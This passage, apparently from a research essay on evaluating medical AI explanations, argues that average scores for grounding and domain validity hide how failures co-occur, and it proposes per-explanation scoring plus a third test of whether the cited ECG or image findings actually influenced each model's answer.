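With a = b = 0.6, the share that passes both is between 0.2 and 0.6. For 100 explanations, all three of these results are consistent with the same two averages:

| Case | Pass both | Pass grounding only | Pass domain validity only | Pass neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same explanations pass both tests | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The results are independent | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
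| Every explanation passes at least one test | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The averages don't distinguish these models, although their explanations fail in different ways. Each of the first model's explanations is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so a doctor who catches one mistake should discard the whole explanation. The third model's explanations always get something right, but 80 out of 100 contain a serious fault.

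The GPT-4V study shows how much the pairing can matter with real data. Based only on the three rates of flawed sections, the share of correct answers with no flaws could be anywhere from 51.5% to 72.8%, and would be about 58% if the flaws were independent. Jin and colleagues counted flaws within each answer, so they could report that 64.5% of the correct answers had none. This is higher than 58% because the flaws tended to occur together in the same answers.

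Xu and colleagues publish only averages, so their results give only a wide range for the share of explanations that meet both standards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MIMIC-IV-ECG, every finding passed the Perception check in 15% of explanations, and the closest reference entry had the true label in 32%. Between 0% and 15% of explanations could therefore have met both standards. If only half of an explanation's findings need to pass, the Perception figure rises to 74%, and the range becomes 6% to 32%.

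The solution is to publish both scores for each explanation. Readers could then count how many explanations pass both tests, examine those that fail only one, and apply weights that suit their own use. They could also check whether false findings tend to accompany particular diagnoses.

### A third column for faithfulness

Each row should also include a test of whether the cited findings influenced the answer, which the other two tests can't show. For the two examples at the start of this section, the rows would look like this:

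| Explanation | Findings true? | Inference sound? | Findings influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, heart attack | No | Yes | Not tested |
| OpenTSLM, inverted T waves | Yes | No | Not tested |

The third column is the hardest to fill. For OpenTSLM, a researcher could turn the T waves upright in the recording and see whether the answer changed. That wouldn't work for Claude, because the recording had no deep Q waves to remove. She could instead edit Claude's sentence about Q waves and let the model continue from there, as CoT-Mediate does with medical images. The effect may also be a matter of degree, so the column should record its size, not just a yes or no.

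Adding a third test makes the averages even less informative. If a, b and c are the shares that pass each test, the share that passes all three is at least a + b + c − 2, or zero if that is negative. If 60% of the explanations pass each test, anywhere from none to 60% of them could pass all three.

No study examined here measures all three properties on the same explanations. ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark comes closest, but it uses fixed questions instead of the models' own explanations, and its tests with a missing or swapped ECG don't show which finding influenced a particular answer. CoT-Mediate is designed to check all three, but its published results cover only influence.

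*Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* found that adding images didn't improve GPT-4V's accuracy, and that the model could answer 76 of 98 clinical questions from the text alone. Many of the accurate image descriptions in Jin and colleagues' study may therefore have had little influence on the answers. But the two studies used different questions, so comparing them can't show which answers, if any, this applies to.

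The 800 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG would be a good place to start, because Xu and colleagues have already run the Perception checks on the models' explanations of them. They would need to rescore the inferences against each model's own diagnosis and rerun the models with the cited findings altered.
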